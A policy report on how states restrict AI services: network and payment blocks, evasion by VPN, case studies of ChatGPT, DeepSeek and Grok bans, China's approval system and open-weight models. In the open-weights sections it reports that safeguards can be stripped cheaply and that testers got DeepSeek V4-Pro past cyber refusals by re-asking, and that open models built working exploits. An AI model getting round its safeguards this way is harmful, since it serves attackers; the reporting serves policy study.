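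Network operators can block a service without the provider's help, which stops people who use it in a browser or already have the app. The block does not stop people who use a VPN. It also fails when a local app sends its users' questions to its own server abroad, which passes them on to the forbidden model, because the operator sees only a connection to the app's server. Blocking is also harder because services often share internet addresses. In September 2024, the social network X briefly reappeared in Brazil, which had suspended it, after X began sending its traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a huge number of websites. Brazilian operators could not block the addresses X was using without cutting off other sites.

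Banks and card companies can refuse payments to the provider. This stops subscribers and small businesses that pay by card, but not free users or people with a foreign bank account. Refusing payments might still hurt the provider badly, because free users cost money to serve and some would otherwise have subscribed.

Business customers are the easiest group for a state to reach, because banks and hospitals answer to its courts. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) points out that many organisations also forbid VPNs on their devices and networks. Even a weak network block may therefore work well in an office. Some governments start with their own staff. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. Such bans do not reach private individuals or employees who use their own phones.

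### How leakage weakens a threat

The earlier calculation of when defiance pays used b for the share of profit that a government can cut off. The rest is what leakage leaves the developer. Let r be the share of its profit V that it keeps when the country tries to exclude it, so that b is 1 − r. The threat of exclusion is then worth only (1 − r)V. If no fine is likely, the developer complies when

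(1 − r)V > K

where K is again the cost of the cheapest way to comply. Take the developer with a V of 15 and a K of 4. If it would keep 80 percent of its profit despite the block, exclusion would cost it only 3, so it ignores the regulator.

This developer stops complying once r rises above 1 − K/V, or 73 percent. In a market ten times as large, with the same compliance cost, r would have to rise above 97 percent. A large country can therefore get a developer to comply even with a leaky block, whereas a small one needs a tight block.

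A government can also tighten a block by ordering several intermediaries to act. Suppose 5 of the profit of 15 comes from subscriptions bought in the app, 6 from those bought on the website and 4 from businesses.

| What the government orders | Profit the developer loses | r | Does it comply at a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores remove the app, and customers worth 3 of the 5 move to the website | 2 | 0.87 | No |
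| Businesses must also stop using the model | 6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Payment companies also cut off half of what is left | 10.5 | 0.30 | Yes |

The order to businesses makes the difference here, although it might affect only a small part of the model's users.

A block gives a government leverage by cutting the developer's profit, but it protects people by cutting use, and it can do much more of one than the other. If a government cut off only payments, every free user could carry on. The developer might lose most of its profit and agree to the government's conditions, but until it did, the block would protect very few people. If the government has refused a model outright, the developer has no conditions to agree to, and the continuing use is a failure of the veto.

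A block's effect also depends on who gets around it. Suppose a chatbot harms a small fraction of the teenagers who confide in it, and a block cuts the number who do so by 90 percent. If those who get around the block are no more vulnerable than the rest, the harm falls by about 90 percent. But if officials fear that a few people will use the model to plan a serious crime, the same block may achieve almost nothing, because those people have the strongest reason to get around it.

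### Seven attempts compared

Governments have tried most of these methods. The table includes Brazil's suspension of X because it shows what a determined state can do to a foreign platform, although the suspension did not target an AI service.

| Service and country | Start | Who restricted access | What the state wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | OpenAI | Information about data use, a way to object, age checks | OpenAI made changes and returned after 28 days |
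| X, Brazil | 30 August 2024 | Network operators | Blocked accounts, a legal representative, payment of fines | X complied and returned after 39 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Late January 2025 | DeepSeek, in app stores only | Answers about personal data, then an end to its processing | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied, and its website stayed reachable |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek, in app stores only | Compliance with Korean privacy law | DeepSeek made changes and downloads resumed after 72 days |
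| DeepSeek, Germany | Notice to app stores on 27 June 2025 | Nobody | An end to unlawful data transfers to China, or withdrawal | Apple and Google declined to block the app |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Network operators | Safeguards against sexual images of real people | Access returned on 1 February, after 22 days |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Network operators | Safeguards against sexual images of real people | Access returned on 23 January, after 12 days |

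Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT after a data breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting masses of personal data to train its models. On 11 April it set conditions for restoring the service. OpenAI had to explain its data processing to users, add an age gate, plan stronger age verification and help run an information campaign, according to iubenda's *OpenAI to lift ban on ChatGPT in Italy*. Most of the conditions were due by 30 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

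The Garante said OpenAI's changes included making extra information available to people in Europe and, "in some cases", elsewhere (ANSA, 2023). This is a small Brussels effect, and it cost OpenAI very little. Meeting the Garante's objection to the training data could have been far more expensive, but OpenAI did not have to train a new model before returning to Italy. The Garante let it rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using the data that does not require each person's consent.

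### DeepSeek's three answers

DeepSeek responded differently to Italy, South Korea and Germany within a few months. It told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it did not operate in Italy and had removed its app from the Italian stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), issued the next day, records that officials could still open the website and that existing users could still log in. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy, and warned of fines and criminal penalties. It addressed the order to two DeepSeek companies in China and gave no instructions to Italian network operators.

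South Korea's privacy regulator recommended a pause, and DeepSeek accepted. The pause applied only to new downloads, so the regulator advised existing users not to enter personal information (Asia Business Daily). In late March the regulator's chair, Ko Hak-su, said DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and would try to obey the law (Asia Business Daily).

Investigators had found that the app sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a company in Beijing. DeepSeek said it had stopped this on 10 April, according to The Express Tribune. It also introduced its first age checks during the inspection, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April with a privacy policy in Korean, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek had accepted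 the regulator's recommendations only in part.

DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea but not in Italy is better explained by the difficulty of complying than by market size, since Italy has slightly more people. South Korea wanted better documents, a local representative, age checks and a legal basis for sending data abroad, and it let DeepSeek resume downloads before everything was settled. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so in Italy DeepSeek would have had to prove that Europeans' data was as safe in China as in the EU, or stop sending it there. If it had accepted this in Italy, it would have had little excuse for refusing in the other EU countries.

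A regulator that cannot or does not order an intermediary to act can still ask it for help, as one did in Germany. On 6 May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its German apps, stop its data transfers to China or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against a fine because she could not enforce it in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). On 27 June she instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

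Such a notice requires a platform to review the material, but the platform decides what to do. Apple and Google both refused to block DeepSeek, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. Her office planned to file a complaint with the companies and, if that failed, to consider an out-of-court dispute procedure. By the end of 2025, it had spent nearly eight months on the case without getting the app removed from any store.

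The companies have a reasonable argument for refusing. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of complicated data protection disputes. An app could also end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another because of non-binding notices. A government that wants to use app stores to enforce a release veto needs the power to give them a binding order, which they or the developer could challenge in court.

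### Grok and X

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to produce sexual images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices in early January and thought the companies' replies relied too much on users reporting abuse.

On 9 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, within a week of Indonesia's block, it said that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for users worldwide. It also said it would stop people from generating such images, but only in countries where they are illegal.

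Indonesia and Malaysia can take only some of the credit. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, and the European Commission was asking questions too. The two countries blocked Grok's separate service but not X, which also included Grok, so their blocks had more effect as a public threat than as a barrier.

Brazil acted much more harshly against X. X had refused to block accounts that the Supreme Court accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy, and it closed its Brazilian office in August 2024. When X failed to name a new legal representative, Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered network operators to block the whole platform. He also threatened anyone who reached X through a VPN with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, then about $9,000. The court took about 18 million reais from the Brazilian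 bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls.

X then blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid the rest of its fines, which totaled nearly 29 million reais. It did not have to change its service elsewhere. Brazil had combined a network block, which raised b, with a penalty it could collect, and its court had found money belonging to a sister company. The case therefore does not show whether the block alone would have been enough.

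The threat to fine VPN users might have reduced evasion of the ban, but it also threatened millions of ordinary people over a dispute with a company. A VPN has many lawful uses, so the authorities cannot identify offenders just by finding out who has one. Brazil could most easily catch people who posted publicly on X during the ban, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question in private leaves no such evidence.

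Companies that complied had to sacrifice fairly little. OpenAI wrote notices, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and X restricted a feature that was already damaging its reputation. DeepSeek refused demands from Italy and Berlin that would have changed where it handled its data. None of these governments told a developer to retrain a frontier model or permanently give up a profitable one, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a block could enforce a real veto.

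### What happened to use after the Italian ban

Italy's ban gave researchers an unusual natural experiment, because ChatGPT disappeared from Italy almost overnight but stayed available in neighboring countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it.

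They also looked for signs that people were getting around the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after it began, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 points higher on Google's scale of relative interest than predicted from other EU countries. The increase averaged 20.6 points over the week. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 percent higher than predicted.

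People who searched for a way around the block did not necessarily find one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN connections. Searches declined later in the week, which could mean that people had found a way back to ChatGPT, as the researchers suggest, or that they had given up. Thousands of Italians may have looked for an alternative route within days, but we cannot tell from the figures what share of ChatGPT's users they were.

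Programmers' overall output did not change significantly. Somewhat surprisingly, among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the researchers counted as less experienced, the chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of this group's suggested changes. More experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks). One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that took time to fix.

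When the researchers corrected for examining many outcomes at once, the higher acceptance rate remained clearly significant, but the rise in output on their main measure did not. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, so the study measures the effect of losing one product, not AI in general.

The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used a smaller sample and reported that output fell by around half in the first two working days. They replaced it with the larger study, which found no such fall. A later paper, *Beyond Code* (2025), found an immediate 8.7 percent drop in the productivity of Italian users.

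*Beyond Code* also explains why leakage makes such estimates too low. Researchers compare everyone in Italy with everyone elsewhere, but some Italians still have ChatGPT. If half of the Italians got around the ban and lost nothing, an average drop of 8.7 percent would mean a drop of 17.4 percent for the other half. A small measured effect could therefore mean that people did not need ChatGPT or that they never lost it.

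### ChatGPT in countries where it is not available

The Italian ban lasted only four weeks. The best evidence on longer restrictions is a study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, who looked for ChatGPT's style in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI does not offer it, mainly China. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart, partly by ChatGPT's overuse of words such as "delve". They then ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before formal publication.

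By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22 percent of preprints from China, compared with 11 percent of those from countries with legal access. No major Chinese chatbot was widely available to the public until Ernie Bot opened at the end of that month. Scientists in China were evidently using ChatGPT or another restricted foreign model.

Chinese researchers may have wanted help with English more than Americans did, and might have used ChatGPT even more without restrictions. To test this, the study compared Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the restricted countries. This makes it less likely that the restrictions suppressed a large demand, although pressure to publish in English could also differ between countries such as China and Japan.

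Some of the study's other results are weaker than they look. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no serious competitor, the researchers found no significant difference in use between restricted and open countries. But the program flagged only about 3 percent of biomedical preprints in those weeks, and it had flagged about 2 percent before ChatGPT existed, so real use was perhaps 1 percent. The margin of error on the difference between countries was nearly 2 percentage points, so the result would have been much the same whether the block worked perfectly or not at all. The comparison over the longer period has another problem, because it runs to March 2024 and includes seven months when people in China could lawfully use a Chinese chatbot.

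Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be more able and more motivated than other workers to evade restrictions. Their method also counts a paper once, no matter how much its authors used the model. Polishing an abstract takes a few minutes, and a whole laboratory could share one account. Leaked use could therefore be very common among scientists and still bring OpenAI little money. The study is strong evidence that the restrictions failed to keep a useful tool away from skilled people who wanted it, but we can't use it to estimate r or how many members of the general public got around them.

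### China's registration system

China has the closest existing equivalent to an "FDA for AI" for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, and they cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

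1. It tests the model against a technical standard. Under the 2024 version, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion and discrimination to infringement of privacy. At least 90 percent of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
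2. It submits the results, with information about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).
3. Officials review the file and can test the model themselves before the national CAC decides whether to register it.
4. If the CAC agrees, it adds the service to a public list, and the company has to display the registration number to users. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

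The process is formally called "filing", but a company cannot lawfully open such a chatbot to the public without it, so the CAC can require tests and veto a release. Much of the testing is political. The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a model that discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings accurately would have trouble passing. China's example therefore shows that a state can run this kind of approval system for many models, but not that the system makes them safe in the sense Western proposals intend.

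The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 700 by the end of 2025. Many of these services are adapted versions of the same few models rather than separate frontier models. Even so, approval does not seem to have kept Chinese companies from launching products quickly.

Foreign models face several barriers in China. The technical standard requires public services built on another company's model to use a registered one, and as far as is publicly known, the CAC has not registered any leading American model. A Chinese start-up therefore cannot offer a GPT-based chatbot under its own name. In early 2023 regulators also told China's large technology companies not to offer access to ChatGPT. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Measures let the CAC tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means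 blocking it with the national filtering system already used against Google and Facebook.

Some developers also keep their own services out of China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and Google does not offer its chatbot Gemini. This makes it hard to tell how well China's filters would block a provider that was trying to reach users there. It also means that China's veto has given it little leverage over these companies, which have not changed their models to win registration even though China has more internet users than any other country. Censoring a model to China's requirements would badly damage their reputations and cause them serious political trouble at home, so K is enormous. Companies with other business in China make a separate version instead. Tesla, for example, put Grok in its American cars but chose models from DeepSeek and ByteDance for the voice assistant in its Chinese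 cars.

Papers that show signs of ChatGPT use are the best-documented evidence that people get around the block. Bao and colleagues also describe a market that appeared soon after ChatGPT's launch, in which people bought and sold accounts and entrepreneurs passed requests through their own servers. Chinese authorities can close a seller's page or app, but another seller can replace it within days.

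Yet most people in China who use a chatbot probably use a registered one. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. No reliable count exists of those who regularly use foreign services through these back routes, but 10 million, to take an illustrative figure, would be 2 percent of the total. China's veto therefore seems to work rather like the FDA's, controlling the main channel while a side trade continues.

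China's block works partly because the approved chatbots are good. A student in Chengdu who cannot reach ChatGPT can use DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen for free, and for most homework will not notice the difference. Italy had no comparable domestic chatbot to offer in April 2023. If a country blocks a popular model without a good approved alternative, more of its people will probably look for a way around the block. Such a country also lacks the filtering system that China has spent more than two decades building. A democracy could hardly build one for AI alone, since the same equipment and legal powers can block a newspaper.

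## Models whose weights anyone can download

Italy, Indonesia and China could block a chatbot because every question has to travel from the user to the provider's server. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer, even offline. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and American businesses use them widely. The United States is therefore a host country for these models, with more power than most host countries over the companies that distribute and run them.

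### Why developers cannot take weights back

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users copy a file directly from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others stayed in circulation, and programmers were soon running altered versions on ordinary laptops.

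The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. They can still train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Sometimes users can get past refusals without changing the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

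The two House committees compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because a company may download the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product for another company, which never learns the model's origin.

If officials discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, they can do little about the existing copies. Old models gradually fall out of use because people prefer better ones, but anyone who values a model for its dangerous abilities has no reason to delete it. A regulator of open-weight models therefore has to make the right decision before release.

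### What the developer could lose

Like Clearview in Europe, a developer that only gives its model away has little that a host country can threaten. But most large Chinese developers also sell hosted access. Suppose a developer earns money in a country only from its hosted service. The government could take away most of that income by blocking the service and the payments for it. The threat might persuade the developer to accept conditions. But if the government carried it out, people could still download the weights, and the developer would have little left to lose.

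Conditions are also harder to meet with open weights. OpenAI can switch off a feature for Europeans alone, but if Moonshot published a safer file for Europe and the original for everyone else, Europeans could download the original. To change what they can run, Moonshot would have to change the model worldwide and bear the full loss of profit elsewhere (L in the earlier calculation). A developer with a lot to lose in Europe might do that, but one with little to lose is more likely to ignore the regulator or to exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did, which may satisfy the law but does not stop Europeans from downloading the model.

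Host countries may gain leverage as developers restrict free use of their models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer. If an American company has to pay Moonshot to use its model, the US government can forbid the payment.

### Who else a government can reach

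If the developer will not cooperate, a government can turn to the site that hosts the files, the cloud provider that runs the model, the businesses that use it, and finally individual users.

Most people download open models from Hugging Face, an American company. A US court could order it to remove a model, which would stop casual users and break software that fetches the model automatically. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China called ModelScope, and people could still share the files by torrent.

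Cloud providers matter more because the largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights alone fill about 500 gigabytes. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need sixteen. A server with eight data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each could hold the model, but typically costs several hundred thousand dollars.

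Many businesses would rather pay someone to run a model than buy such a machine. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent and says its Chinese models run only through approved American providers, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, lists versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 from Fireworks and Together, two American companies that run models for others. The US government could order these companies to stop running the models without China's help.

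A government could also order businesses to stop using a model, if it knew which businesses used it. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. Cursor's users would not necessarily know this. The House committees therefore want an "AI bill of materials", in effect a list of the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

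Nobody has a good count of American use of open-weight models. The best recent figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards customers' requests to many models and measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. Hindustan Times reported that the three most popular models on the service in October were all Chinese.

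OpenRouter's figures may exaggerate the Chinese share, because it probably attracts customers who shop around on price, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But they also leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machines, which is the use a regulator would find hardest to stop. Download counts are not a reliable measure of use either, because one company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while another's software may download the same file every time it restarts.

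### Do open weights defeat any veto?

The common objection that open weights make release vetoes pointless applies much more to a skilled individual than to a whole economy. If the United States ordered cloud providers and businesses to stop using Chinese models, Airbnb would have to replace the ones it uses, and so would the many companies whose customers use such models without knowing it. The government would control the main supply, as the FDA does with medicines, though some people would still get the models elsewhere.

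The people who most worry a security agency may be among those who get models through unofficial channels. They can rent the hardware instead of buying it. If a data-centre chip rents for $3 an hour, eight cost $24 an hour. A provider in another country may not care what the customer does with them. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

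In the autumn of 2026, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers since February 2025, but that could not stop an attacker from running it on another machine.

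The need for expensive hardware also protects a country only for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding by Epoch's researchers that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If large open models take about four months to catch up with the frontier and models that run on home computers take twelve, a government has roughly eight months in which orders to cloud providers can limit most use of a new ability before people can run something similar at home.

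### What a recall could mean in Europe

The European Commission can request the withdrawal or recall of a model, but the AI Act defines those terms only for finished AI systems such as chatbots. For weights, withdrawal would presumably mean ending further supply, and recall would mean getting existing users to return the model or stop running it.

The developer can delete the weights from its own pages, ask Hugging Face to do the same, and tell known users to stop, but it cannot disable their copies. It may not be able to cancel their permission to use them either, because Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, grants expressly irrevocable rights. A recall would therefore be mostly a public warning. Hospitals and banks would probably comply with it, but a person with a private copy could ignore it. National authorities could also order European companies to withdraw risky products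 built on the model.

People who modify a model mostly avoid its developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become the model's provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24. A few thousand dollars buys perhaps 3 × 10^21 calculations, several hundred times less than the threshold. Someone could remove every safeguard from Kimi K2.5 and publish the result without becoming its provider under this test.

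The EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from appointing an EU representative and from preparing the usual technical documents. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models probably do not qualify.

But some very capable models may fall below the 10^25 training calculations at which the Act presumes a systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took around half that many. Kimi K2.5 still scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch speculatively estimates took eleven times as much computing. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, however much computing it took, but it has to do so model by model. Newer Chinese models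 may have crossed the threshold. Developers may also lose the exemption by charging large users, since the guidelines do not treat a licence with such conditions as open source.

### American restrictions on Chinese models

Governments have found it easiest to restrict their own use. The Pentagon's information-systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia also kept it off government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The defence act for 2026 prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its associated investment firm, High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National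 Defense Authorization Act*.

On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. Contractors must check their government work for these products and report any they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders but did not detail their reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

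DHS's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's app than to its downloadable weights. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists the storage of data on servers in China, the collection of personal information when users create accounts, and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. If an agency ran the weights on its own server, nobody would need an account and no data would have to leave that server. The model could still contain hidden flaws, although Uren calls the House committees' account of such dangers "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect.

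Even the federal government has trouble knowing which AI models it runs. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations.

The DHS order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. Critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's weights might count as an import and carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Hawley's bill has not become law. A June 2025 bill covers only federal agencies (Baksh and Friedman, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, 2025). A September 2026 bill would promote American open models and publicise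 the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

Officials have also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu is already on it, yet anyone can download the company's weights, because the list mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may receive from it. Zhipu's case casts doubt on the claim in ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology.

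Current proposals focus on businesses the government can reach. The House committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The administration has discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The committees also want the United States to build a competitive open-weight model, which Uren thinks is their best idea. China's block on ChatGPT supports his view, because having good approved chatbots makes the block easier for people there to live with.

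### Would a ban violate free speech?

A US ban on publishing or downloading weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the government regulated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish the source code of his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the government's licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

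Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, which programmers can read. Nobody can learn what Moonshot's engineers think by reading a trillion numbers. Researchers study weights to understand how models work, which gives publishers some claim to protection. But courts also allow limits aimed at what code does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a website for posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs.

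A Chinese company in Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad. The emergency-powers statute that presidents use to block foreign transactions also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok in court in 2020.

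In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, mainly because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's app. It would apply less easily to weights on an American server, which send no data to China. A rule that forbids power companies from running a certain model should be easier to defend than a ban on the app or the weights, because it regulates how a business operates and leaves everyone free to publish and study the weights.

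### How much time a refusal buys

A regulator that refuses a closed model also has to consider how soon an open-weight model will match it. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar capability.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better, according to an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag averaged four months, up from about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This method favors open models because it allows for statistical uncertainty in the scores. If an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag would be six months.

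Suppose a country refuses a closed model on the day it launches elsewhere and keeps refusing it for 12 months. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the refusal keeps the general capability out for about four months. For the other eight, it withholds only one product, because people can get similar performance from an open model. If officials took two months to decide while people were already using the model, the refusal would keep the capability out for only two months. If the refused model is itself open-weight, people can download it straight away despite the refusal.

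The country could gain more time by also banning businesses and cloud providers from using unapproved open models. The ban would not stop a determined individual, but it would give the eight months some value.

CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and AISI have both compared the open model GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Their results and Epoch's show how much the lag depends on the ability being measured.

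| What the test measured | Who measured it | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| General capability | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
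| Cybersecurity index | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading open models | About 7 months |

A regulator usually fears a particular ability, and an average can hide how far behind open models are on it. If open models are 3 months behind the frontier on nine abilities and 13 months behind on a tenth, the average lag is 4 months. A regulator worried about the tenth ability would have more than a year before open models caught up. If they were already level with the frontier on that ability, it would have no time.

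Public benchmarks may also understate the lag. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by researchers who run a private benchmark, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Large jumps are especially hard to predict. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat them. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general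 release five months earlier. The committees' foreword does not name the developer, which, as an American competitor, might have an interest in making a Chinese model sound dangerous.

Epoch AI's own experiment gives more direct evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do. Software companies sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

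The lag also depends on what a few Chinese companies and their government decide. Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to its leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the lag could grow quickly. American agencies accuse several of these developers of training their models on answers from American ones. If that training has helped them catch up, they would need longer to match a model that nobody could use. But one host country's refusal would not slow them much, because they could still use the model through other countries.

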